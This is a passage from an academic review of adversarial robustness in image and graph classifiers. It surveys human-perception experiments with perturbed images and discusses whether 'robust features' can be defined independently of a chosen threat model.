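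These images are not invariance adversarial examples, because the network's answer changed along with people's. The benchmark marks the new answer wrong and would have marked the old label correct. A threat model that is too wide can therefore make a network that follows human judgement look less robust than it is. The same problem may affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would teach the network to label "horse".

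Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100. Attacks within 8/255 on a strongly defended network made a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the network. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from two images and one audience.

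Whether a perturbation misleads people seems to depend on how the attacker finds it as well as on its size. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more easily than images made by attacking ordinary ones. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains both kinds of image. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly find perturbations that are meaningless to people, which may be why those that change an image's correct label went unnoticed for so long.

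### Tasks with a computable oracle

Human judges are slow, and they can't judge some kinds of data. For example, graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network from each node's attributes and links, and nobody can tell by looking whether a few added links have changed a node's true class. The usual threat model simply limits how many links the adversary may add or remove.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues replaced the oracle with a reference classifier. They generated graphs from a known probability model, so they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack. For most nodes, this class had changed in a large share of the graphs in the common perturbation sets. Many nodes have only a few links, so a small budget is enough to replace all of them.

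Gosch and colleagues found that every network they tested kept its answer beyond the point where the class changed, which they call over-robustness. This accounted for a considerable part of the robustness measured by the usual test, which can't detect over-robustness. For example, a classifier that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples, because its answer never changes, but it is over-robust wherever the true class changes. Adding the known labels of neighbouring nodes to the networks' calculations greatly reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or ordinary robustness. They also proved that, when the reference is the best possible classifier and the task is to classify one newly added node, perfect robustness in their sense doesn't require any loss of accuracy. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict because a test demands the old label where a new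 one is correct.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made images of curves and tested whether networks could tell if each curve crosses itself. A program computes the correct label from the curve's coordinates, so the label can be updated whenever the shape changes. The most effective attack on the shape lowered a network's accuracy only from 98.75% to 94.8%, measured against the updated labels. Larger changes of shape altered more labels but did not fool the network more often, and some made the picture easier to read. Under the old labels, each correct change of answer would have counted as an error. Changing pixels directly, with an ℓ2 perturbation that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, so the network still had many ordinary adversarial examples.

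### Insensitivity far from any image

Invariance adversarial examples lie close to real images by definition, but networks also ignore changes of meaning much further from real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images by adjusting random noise until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. Many of these images look like noise to a person. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 20. Across 18 networks, the generated images varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even for the best networks they varied in far more dimensions than photographs did.

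The comparison probably overstates the gap, because photographs are only some of the images people would accept as cats. People still see a cat in a photograph after every pixel has been slightly altered, and those alterations can point in any of the 3,072 directions. But people would not call the noise images cats.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with real images and destroying as much of them as possible while the network still classified them correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 changes of about 16, the attacked network gave every image its original label with almost full confidence. A second network, used as a rough substitute for human viewers, recognised 48.5% of the images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. These images do not meet the definition of an invariance adversarial example, because the changes have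 a minimum size and no maximum, and because people tend to see no object in them, while the definition requires people to see a different object.

Borji found this insensitivity in undefended networks, and an adversarially trained network resisted the attack no better, so adversarial training is not its origin. But in the MNIST experiments, adversarial training caused a related failure to occur close to real images, inside the ball where robustness is tested.

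## Whether human perception gives a fixed standard

Laidlaw and colleagues defined their threat model by the changes that people cannot see, and Tramèr and colleagues took the correct label of an altered digit to be the one that people agree on. Both approaches use human perception as a fixed standard for judging networks. But researchers can also attack people, by showing them perturbed images and counting the answers that change. Experiments since 2018 suggest that there is no single size of perturbation at which answers change for all viewers and viewing times, and so no such size that researchers could use to decide which features count as robust.

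### Adversarial images seen for a moment

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. People make mistakes on displays this short even when the images are unmodified, which makes small effects easier to measure.

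To make the perturbations, the researchers attacked ten networks at once. They placed a layer in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the image, where human vision is less sharp. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual radius of 8/255. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

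People also made more mistakes on the aligned perturbations. Each participant worked with up to three pairs of classes, which gave 91 comparisons of a person's accuracy on the adversarial images and on the control, and accuracy was lower on the adversarial images in 61 of them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and gave an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial images, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations.

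To test whether the perturbations had simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes they could choose from, such as an aeroplane when the choices were "cat" and "dog". They perturbed each picture towards one of the two classes, with a slightly larger limit of 40 steps. Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations did push their answers in the intended direction.

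Elsayed and colleagues maintain, on informal evidence, that these perturbations generally do not change the answer of someone with unlimited viewing time, and they treat that answer as correct. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test on 50 new people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial images and 8.9% on the control. They accept that some of this gap may come from perturbations that cover the details people need to tell cats from dogs.

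### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and removed the time limit. Each trial showed two altered versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same thing, the content of the photograph could not decide the answer. They ran three experiments with different pairs, each on nearly 400 people recruited online:

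- Both versions showed a cat, and the perturbations made one more cat-like and the other less cat-like to a group of networks.
- The photograph showed something other than a cat. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- The two versions had perturbations towards two different classes, neither of which was in the photograph, and the question alternated between the two.

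People chose the version the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the cat photograph experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Each design rules out an explanation that another leaves open. For instance, the perturbations to the cat photographs could have worked by sharpening or blurring the picture, but that cannot explain why people in another experiment chose differently between the same two images when the question changed.

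The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and was already measurable at 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. At that size it was small, 0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations in each experiment. In the experiment with two different target classes, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the images.

These results weaken Ilyas and colleagues' argument that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people. Their assumption that the perturbations don't affect how people classify images roughly held, since people made few errors even at 16 steps when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to label single images. But the same kind of perturbation shifted people's judgments when they compared images. People may be sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use, but give them so little weight that they hardly ever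 change the label people choose.

How much people and networks agree depends on how researchers test this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate which labels a machine would give to images designed to fool it, including altered digits, photographs of 3D objects and patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found this agreement weak and highly variable between participants and images. They attribute much of it to educated guesses, since someone choosing from only a few labels can match one to a colour in the image. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance. The forced-choice experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues also measure a bias between two options, so they do not show that anyone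 saw a cat.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs from nine animal classes, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. With colour values between 0 and 1, two of these photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2. They estimated that people's answers withstand random noise up to an ℓ2 size of 30. They then showed people adversarially perturbed images for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards, and asked them to pick one of the nine classes. In all, 119 people took part online.

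Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Those made with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at a perturbation size of 30. When a perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. The share choosing the target class first passed 10% at a size of about 9. Moving an image a distance of 30 straight towards a real photograph of the target class had no such effect, because that is less than a quarter of the way to a typical photograph.

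In the terms used for networks, people's robust accuracy on this task is at most about 10% at an ℓ2 radius of 30, which is no better than guessing. The test with random noise had made people look robust at that radius. The true figure could be lower still, because an attack on a network finds only the human weaknesses that the network shares. People still outperformed the networks, since perturbations had to be about twice as large to disturb people as much as they disturbed a second network trained in the same way.

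Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class than networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Limiting the perturbation itself in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 seemed to make little difference, but Gaziv and colleagues judged this only by eye.

Adversarially trained networks may be good guides to human perception because they respond to images more as the brain does. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examined this using recordings of brain activity from four people viewing 1,000 photographs. For each of three brain regions, which respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, the study fitted a linear formula that predicts the region's response from a network's internal activations. Predictions from fourteen widely used networks were about equally accurate. But an ℓ2 perturbation of size 5, which people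 in a small pilot test could not detect, drastically changed the predictions from ordinary networks and had much less effect on those from adversarially trained ones. Larger perturbations made with the adversarially trained networks also altered images in ways that fit each region, such as making them more or less like faces for the face region.

All of these results held under ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. They compare groups of networks that differ greatly in robustness, so a change of norm would be less likely to reverse them than to reverse the verdict on a feature close to its critical radius. However, McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked formulas that predict brain activity and did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed images. They assume that brain responses barely change under a perturbation people cannot detect, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how the brain responds to noise targeted in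 this way. The 2-step perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues are a reason for caution, since they shifted people's choices with an ℓ2 size of at most 3.5.

### Images that networks confuse and people do not

A network that shared human perception would have to resist the changes people ignore and react to the changes people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the second requirement in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise until the activations it produced at one stage of a network nearly matched those of a photograph. From that stage on, the network processes the two images almost identically and gives them the same label. They call the resulting image a model metamer, after the term for stimuli that differ physically but that people cannot tell apart.

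About 20 people in each experiment sorted these images into 16 categories. People usually recognised images matched at early stages. For all ten standard vision networks, recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many images looked like noise. A perceptual distance that compares only a network's final descriptions of two images, such as the CLIP-based one, could fail in the same way and place a photograph close to a patch of noise.

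Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise, but not fully recognisable. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help in the same way. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, and people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's. Robustness inside a norm ball is therefore an unreliable measure of how closely a network's perception matches human perception.

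### The frequencies people use

An ℓ2 ball allows the same amount of change at every frequency, but people are more sensitive to some frequencies than others. To measure this sensitivity in both people and networks, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had 14 people and 76 networks sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. They first turned the photographs grey, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added random noise within one of seven frequency bands, at several strengths. For each band, they found how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. Yin and colleagues had earlier mapped the sensitivity of networks in a similar way, but without testing people.

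Noise disrupted people only within a band one octave wide, in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. Sensitivity typically peaks at 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so their highest frequency was 5 to 63 times their lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to disrupt people can therefore still disrupt a network. People tolerate less ℓ2 noise in the middle of the spectrum than at either end, so no single ℓ2 radius describes their tolerance.

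Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but it also made their frequency bands even wider and so less like the human band. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but favouring the human band did not make Shao and colleagues' networks more robust. Favouring both the human band and the very lowest frequencies also left networks less robust than an ordinary one.

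The human band also depends on the image. A CIFAR-10 picture cannot contain patterns finer than 16 cycles per image, so it has nothing in the human band of 28 to 56 cycles. People can still recognise such pictures, presumably from coarser patterns. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering frequencies out of an image and masking them with noise give different results in people. Their band describes which noise does the most harm when every frequency is present, and it does not include every frequency people can use.

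### Why people have no single radius

The following table puts the experiments on a common scale, in steps of 1/255. For ℓ∞ perturbations it gives the most any colour value could change, and for ℓ2 perturbations the root-mean-square change on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Source and size of perturbation | Change per value | What people did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, ℓ∞ | Up to 2 | Compared two images, no time limit | 52% of choices followed the perturbation |
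| Adversarially trained network, ℓ2 size 9 | About 6 | Chose among nine classes after 200 ms | Just over 10% chose the target class |
| Ordinary networks, ℓ∞ | Up to 16 | Labelled single images | Few errors |
| Random noise, ℓ2 size 30 | About 20 | Labelled single images | Little effect |
| Adversarially trained network, ℓ2 size 30 | About 20 | Chose among nine classes after 200 ms | About 90% of answers changed |
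| Ordinary networks, ℓ∞ | Up to 32 | Chose between two classes after 63 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |

Like networks, people change their answers once a perturbation is large enough, but how large it must be depends on its direction. Perturbations averaging 20 steps reversed nearly every answer when they were made with an adversarially trained network, while random ones of the same size had almost no effect. Perturbations of up to 32 steps made with ordinary networks left most answers unchanged, even when people had only a glimpse.

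Viewing time matters more for some perturbations than for others. Gaziv and colleagues varied it from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little difference. This suggests that their larger perturbations had made the picture look like another animal, which a longer look would not undo. Elsayed and colleagues, whose perturbations left the original animal visible, expect a longer look to correct most mistakes.

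The same ℓ2 radius allows a larger change per value on a smaller image. An ℓ2 change of 30 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by about 0.54, more than half the full range, but on a 224-by-224 image it would move each value by only 0.08. The radius of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds, value for value, to about 3.5 on the larger image. That is well below the 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues began to steer people's perception, so it remains plausible that the CIFAR-10 radius leaves labels unchanged.

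The displayed size of an image probably matters too, because people see sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field. Elsayed and colleagues showed images about 14 degrees wide, and Gaziv and colleagues showed images about 6 degrees wide. A fine perturbation near the edge of the larger image could be invisible to someone looking at its centre. Neither study varied the display size, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

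The radius also depends on the task. A person can be sensitive to a change of 2 steps when comparing two altered images, but may still label an image correctly after a change of 16. A radius based on human perception is therefore defined only for a particular question, image and set of viewing conditions.

### Where people agree

People still agree on most images despite this variation. The 14 people Subramanian and colleagues tested differed so little that the researchers averaged their results. When Tramèr and colleagues studied altered digits, the judges never agreed on a new label for an unmodified digit. The disagreements Dujmović and colleagues found were about adversarial images, many of which show no ordinary object.

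Suppose that each person, under given viewing conditions, has a set of changes that leave the label the same, and that some changes belong to all of these sets. By the subset rule, a feature that fails under the shared changes is non-robust for everyone, and a feature that survives every change in every set is robust for everyone. Differences between people or conditions affect only the features that survive the shared changes but fail under others that only some people or conditions allow.

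A researcher can use a small radius to show that a feature is non-robust without knowing exactly where human judgement changes. Showing that a feature is robust in the sense people care about is harder, because it has to withstand the large and varied changes at the limit of what people accept. Gaziv and colleagues' results show that this limit is hard to find, because the changes that first alter people's answers lie in rare directions that random noise almost never hits.

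### Imperceptible, noticeable and label-changing perturbations

Much of the disagreement about a human standard comes from treating three kinds of change as one. If a change is imperceptible, people cannot tell the changed input from the original, even when they compare the two. If it is noticeable but keeps the label, they see the difference but still name the same object. If it changes the label, they name a different object.

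Testing whether people can see a change requires a different experiment from testing whether the change affects what they recognise. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two images were the same, which tests for imperceptible changes. Feather and colleagues avoided that question because people can spot a difference using details that have nothing to do with recognising the object, and asked for a category instead. People can notice a change and still choose the same category, so neither test can replace the other.

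The threat model depends on which changes the adversary can make. In the true perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, the adversary can make only imperceptible changes. In their unrestricted threat model, it can make any change that keeps the label. A norm ball that is too wide also allows changes that alter the label.

A detail in the design of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment illustrates what this does to features. They left photographs with large green lawns out of the cat-and-dog test, because nearly all of them showed dogs. A green background is therefore a useful feature for telling the two apart. Compare it with a faint pattern that only a network picks up, and with the shape of the animal:

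| Feature | Imperceptible changes only | Any change that keeps the label | Label changes allowed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | Non-robust | Non-robust | Non-robust |
| Green background | Robust | Non-robust | Non-robust |
| Shape of the animal | Robust | Robust | Non-robust |

Nobody can turn a lawn into a carpet invisibly, but an adversary who may make visible changes can do it while the dog remains a dog. The shape fails only when the adversary can turn the dog into a cat. (The table is idealised. An adversary could hide most of a dog's body and leave its face, and people would still recognise it.)

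The boundary between a noticeable change and one that changes the label also depends on the viewer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if an adversarial example had to produce an answer that differs from human judgement, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. They instead treat the original photograph's label as correct, because an unhurried viewer would still give it to the altered image. One of their pictures shows a spider that hurried participants often took for a snake, so its perturbation changes the label only if a hurried viewer decides what the label is.

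## Whether robustness can be defined without choosing a threat model

Pixel norms, learned distances and human judgement each give a set of changes that an adversary may make, and each leaves researchers to choose a radius, a network or a group of viewers. This suggests an argument that "robust" has no meaning of its own:

1. A feature is robust or non-robust only with respect to a set of allowed changes.
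2. Every feature that is robust under one reasonable set is non-robust under another.
3. No reasonable set has a better claim than the others to settle the matter.
4. Therefore, no feature is robust without qualification.

If no feature survives every reasonable set, and no single set decides the matter, the unqualified word has nothing left to mean.

### Robustness as a relation

The premise that robustness depends on a set of changes is the hardest to dispute. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that it holds throughout machine learning. They define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. In everyday speech, by contrast, a coffee machine is robust if it is generally reliable. A full definition also specifies the domain (which changes to the modifier count) and the tolerance (how much the target may vary).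 For a feature, the target is its correlation with the label, the modifier is the input and the domain is the threat model. The tolerance in Ilyas and colleagues' definition is wide, since a feature whose correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.01 still counts as robust.

Definitions of robustness that don't use the label still need a domain. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls a feature inside a network γ-robust for a particular corruption, such as fog or blur, if the corruption distorts it by less than γ. A feature can therefore be robust for fog but not for blur.

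Garg and colleagues, whose definition also leaves out the label, construct robust features by connecting every pair of data points within a chosen distance of each other. They then give each point a number, so that connected points have similar numbers while the numbers as a whole vary by a fixed amount. They also prove that, in some cases, if this method finds no robust feature, then no function that varies enough across the dataset is robust. Whether a dataset has any robust features therefore depends on the chosen distance as well as the data, because a different distance would connect different points.

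A relation can still define an unqualified property. A person can only be taller than someone else, but whoever is taller than everyone else is simply the tallest. Similarly, a feature that survived every reasonable set of perturbations would be robust without qualification.

### Features that survive every reasonable set

Some features are robust under one reasonable set of perturbations but not under another. The single pixel on a white stroke, for example, survives small ℓ∞ changes but not a small shift. Such examples don't show that every feature changes status, which the argument requires.

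Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that some features are robust to at least a few perturbation sets at once. Jiang and Singh's best network had a union accuracy of 53.3% under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. This network can be turned into a binary feature by splitting the ten classes into two groups of five, labeled +1 and −1, and using the label of the group that contains its predicted class. The feature is right whenever the network is right, so its worst-case correlation with the group label is at least 0.533 − 0.467 = 0.066. It is therefore barely robust under all three norms, and stronger attacks might lower the figure. Adding more perturbation sets could also make the feature non-robust. When Rowe and colleagues let the adversary add full ℓ∞ noise to a rotated or shifted image, their best network kept 35.3% accuracy, which is too low for this calculation to guarantee a robust feature.

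The theorems on mutually exclusive perturbations prove that on some data no feature is robust under both of two perturbation sets. This seems to support the premise, but the theorems hold for every classifier, including an oracle that gives each input its true label. Averaged over the two adversaries of Theorem 1, the oracle's answer must therefore differ from the original label on at least half of the inputs, so at least one adversary can change the true label of some inputs.

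Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had raised a similar objection to the data distribution from Tsipras and colleagues that Tramèr and Boneh later used. They pointed out that the adversary can change which label is most likely under the distribution. In the version where the strong number always equals the label, the ℓ1 adversary can reverse that number's sign, which changes the true label from +1 to −1.

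If every reasonable set of changes contains only changes that keep the true label, then the true label is itself a feature that is robust under all of them, with a worst-case correlation of 1. So the claim that every feature fails under some reasonable set can be true only if some reasonable sets include changes that alter the true label.

### Four candidates for a privileged set

The remaining premise is that no perturbation set has a better claim to define robustness than the others. This seems right for norm balls. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the norm and the radius as modelling assumptions, and describes the norm ball as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, observe that researchers are actually interested in natural or imperceptible changes,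 and use norm balls partly because training requires an explicit set. If norm balls are substitutes for sets of natural or imperceptible changes, those sets may have a better claim.

Four definitions try to name such a set. They call a feature robust if it survives:

- every set in an agreed family;
- every imperceptible change;
- every change that keeps the true label;
- every change that stays within the data distribution.

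An invented dataset of square photographs, half of birds and half of bicycles, can test them. On average, the centre of the bird is 65% of the way up the picture and the centre of the bicycle 35%, so the object's position is a useful feature. Feathers leave a fine texture that is too faint for people to see. A large shop logo covers one corner of 95% of the bicycle photographs and none of the bird photographs. The logo is an accident of how someone collected the data, like the hooks at the edges of X-ray images that, as Freiesleben and Grote recount, a network used to diagnose pneumonia. The definitions give these verdicts:

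| Allowed changes | Position | Fine texture | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed family (three norm balls, shifts of up to 10%) | Robust | Non-robust | Robust |
| Imperceptible | Robust | Non-robust | Robust |
| Label-preserving | Non-robust | Non-robust | Non-robust |
| Within the data distribution, small changes only | Depends on the limit | Robust | Robust |

### An agreed family

A family of sets is easy to use. Montasser and colleagues note that anyone with a perfect attack for each set can attack the union by running each attack in turn. But whether a feature counts as robust still depends on which sets are in the family. The birds' average height above the middle of the picture is +0.15 and the bicycles' is −0.15. Shifts of up to 10% can reduce these to +0.05 and −0.05, so position is robust. If the family allowed shifts of 20%, position would be non-robust.

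The logo counts as robust because nothing in the family can add or remove it. A researcher could include adding and removing logos in the family, but would first have to know that the logo matters. An agreed family therefore tends to miss artefacts that nobody has noticed.

### Imperceptible changes

The faint texture is not robust under this definition but the logo is, as with the faint pattern and the green lawn in the cat-and-dog example. Position is also robust, because moving a bird most of the way down the picture is visible. The definition therefore does not separate relevant features from accidental ones. It also has no fixed boundary, because what people notice varies with the viewer and the conditions.

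A classifier also cannot be robust on every realistic image unless it gives the same answer on all of them. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves this for a definition that calls a model robust on an image if its answer is the same on all sufficiently similar images. Suppose that a sequence of realistic images leads from a bird to a bicycle, and that each image is sufficiently similar to the next. If the classifier answers "bird" on the first image, robustness requires "bird" on the second, then on the third, and so on until it calls the bicycle a bird. The proof works for any fixed distance and radius if realistic images form a connected space, and for any notion of similarity that links all images by such chains. Imperceptible difference is plausibly one such notion.

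The chain implies that a yes-or-no feature that keeps its value under every imperceptible change to every image must be constant. It does not exclude robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because their definition averages over inputs and tolerates failures on images near the boundary.

Hornischer also considers letting the radius vary between images but finds this too weak, because any image that isn't exactly on a decision boundary usually has some radius, however tiny, within which the answer stays the same. He sees a probabilistic definition, which replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one, as a promising middle way.

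### Label-preserving changes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that removes the norm. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. Attackers know everything about the model and may submit any picture, whether or not it resembles one in a dataset. An attack succeeds if the model names one object when all the human judges agree that the picture clearly shows the other. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first model to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

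The corresponding threat model lets the adversary replace an image with any other image that has the same true label. Its effect on features follows from the definition of worst-case correlation:

1. Let birds have the label +1 and bicycles −1, and let the two classes be equally common.
2. For every picture of a bird, the adversary can choose the bird picture on which the feature f is lowest. Call this lowest value a. It is the same for every bird picture, because the adversary has the same pictures to choose from.
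3. For every picture of a bicycle, the adversary can choose the bicycle picture on which f is highest. Call this value b. The product y·f is then −b.
4. The worst-case correlation is therefore ½·a − ½·b = (a − b)/2.
5. This is positive only if a is greater than b, so that f is higher on every bird picture than on any bicycle picture. A threshold halfway between a and b then classifies every clear picture correctly.

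In the other direction, a classifier that is right on every clear picture, with outputs +1 and −1, has a = 1 and b = −1, and so a worst-case correlation of 1. Under this threat model, a robust feature is a correct classifier, give or take a threshold. (If a or b is a limit that f approaches but never reaches, the result is the same.)

This holds only if the classes are balanced. If 90% of the pictures showed birds, the worst-case correlation would be 0.9·a − 0.1·b. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, it would be 0.08, so the feature would count as robust even though its values for the two classes overlap.

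All three test features fail. A bird can sit at the bottom of the picture, a blurred bird has no visible feather texture, and the adversary can add the logo to a photograph of a bird. This is the right result for the logo, and no one had to know about it in advance. But the cues that people use fail as well. A beak detector is non-robust because a bird can face away from the camera, and an outline detector is non-robust because a close-up of a bird's head is still a picture of a bird. Only a feature that already contains the whole answer is robust here, so robust features can no longer be the parts from which a classifier builds its answer, as they are for Ilyas and colleagues. The difficulty is similar to the one in Lemma 4, which states that a distance that agrees with the oracle is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

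Allowing a model to abstain weakens the requirement. A model that answers "bird" when it finds a clear beak, "bicycle" when it finds clear wheels, and otherwise abstains might never be confidently wrong. Treated as a feature with values +1, −1 and 0, it is non-robust by the formal definition, because the adversary can always find a picture on which it abstains, so its worst-case correlation is 0. Yet it could win the contest if it answered enough ordinary pictures. Under these rules, a model can rely on a cue that an adversary can hide, as long as the adversary cannot make the cue indicate the wrong object. Beaks might meet this condition, but position and the logo do not.

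Label-preserving changes also avoid Hornischer's chain, because steps that each keep the label cannot lead from a bird to a bicycle. The chain has to pass through pictures that the judges find ambiguous, and the contest excludes those pictures.

Label-preserving changes are a less arbitrary threat model than a norm ball. Usefulness already depends on the labels, so this threat model adds no norm, radius or viewer's threshold, only an oracle that extends the labels to every possible picture. Whether a feature is robust still depends on the task, since replacing a robin with a finch keeps the label "bird" but changes the species. Once the task and oracle are fixed, "robust" needs no further qualification. The argument for relativity therefore fails, but only for features that amount to correct classifiers. Every other feature fails under some label-preserving change, so calling it robust requires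 specifying a smaller set of changes.

### Changes within the data distribution

Stutz and colleagues limit the adversary to images the data distribution could have produced. They assume that realistic images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image on this manifold that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable.

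To know the manifold exactly, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. For real datasets, such as handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, they approximated the manifold by training a separate generative network for each class. Each network turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The adversary can change each number in the code by at most 0.3.

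Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 0.3 left the manifold almost at right angles. For the letter images, the closest realistic image to an attacked image was almost always the original. On-manifold attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. When the researchers increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as ordinary test errors became rarer. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the researchers used adversarial training. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data.

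Fine texture is usually considered non-robust because an invisible change can erase it, but it counts as robust under this definition. A camera would not produce a sharp photograph of a bird without feather texture, so the adversary may not create one. The definition excludes the perturbations that led researchers to distinguish robust from non-robust features.

The limit of 0.3 is an ℓ∞ radius, applied to the latent code instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues argue that a norm is much more meaningful there. This is plausible, since a small change to the code slants a letter or makes it bolder. But the researcher still chooses a norm, a radius and a way of encoding images. How far an object may move under such a limit depends on how the code represents position.

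Without a limit, the adversary can replace an image with any realistic image of the same class. The derivation for label-preserving changes then applies only to realistic images, and a feature is robust only if it separates the classes throughout the distribution. The logo isn't robust because 5% of the bicycle photographs don't have it. If every bicycle photograph had it, the logo would be as robust as the label. It would then be an overly robust feature, because the adversary could never switch to a bicycle without a logo.

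"Within the distribution" also needs a definition. Cameras add random noise, so almost any small perturbation has a tiny probability of occurring naturally. Someone has to decide how improbable an image must be to count as unrealistic.

### Learning without knowing the set

Some theoretical work asks how well a learner can do without an explicit set of allowed perturbations. Montasser and colleagues let the learner consult a perfect attack oracle. Unlike the oracle that supplies true labels, this one takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either confirms that no allowed perturbation fools the classifier or returns one that does. They proved that a learner can become robust in this way, whatever the set, exactly when the class of possible classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best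 learner when examples arrive one at a time.

Even classifiers that only check whether a number exceeds a threshold fail this condition. An opponent who doesn't commit to a threshold can always present the midpoint of the interval that could still contain it and declare the learner's answer wrong. The interval halves each time but never vanishes, so the mistakes never end and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

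Montasser and colleagues point out that a programmer still has to specify the set of allowed perturbations inside a perfect attack oracle. The training algorithm can be general, but the robustness it produces is to that set. They also study imperfect attackers, for which the guarantee covers future attacks by the same attacker, provided that the attacker does not adapt. In another version, the learner observes a real attacker and updates its classifier after each successful attack. The set then depends on who is attacking instead of on the researcher's choice. This is sensible for security but gives little information about features in general.

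*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* considers a learner who trains against a source threat model S and then faces a larger target threat model T. Its bound uses the variation of the network's features, which is the largest difference between their values on two inputs that the adversary can reach, averaged over the data. For a single feature f, the reasoning gives

worst-case correlation under T ≥ E[ y·f(x) ] − (variation of f under T).

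A feature is robust if it varies little under T and is useful enough. But the learner can measure variation only under S, so the paper assumes an expansion function that bounds the variation under T in terms of the variation under S.

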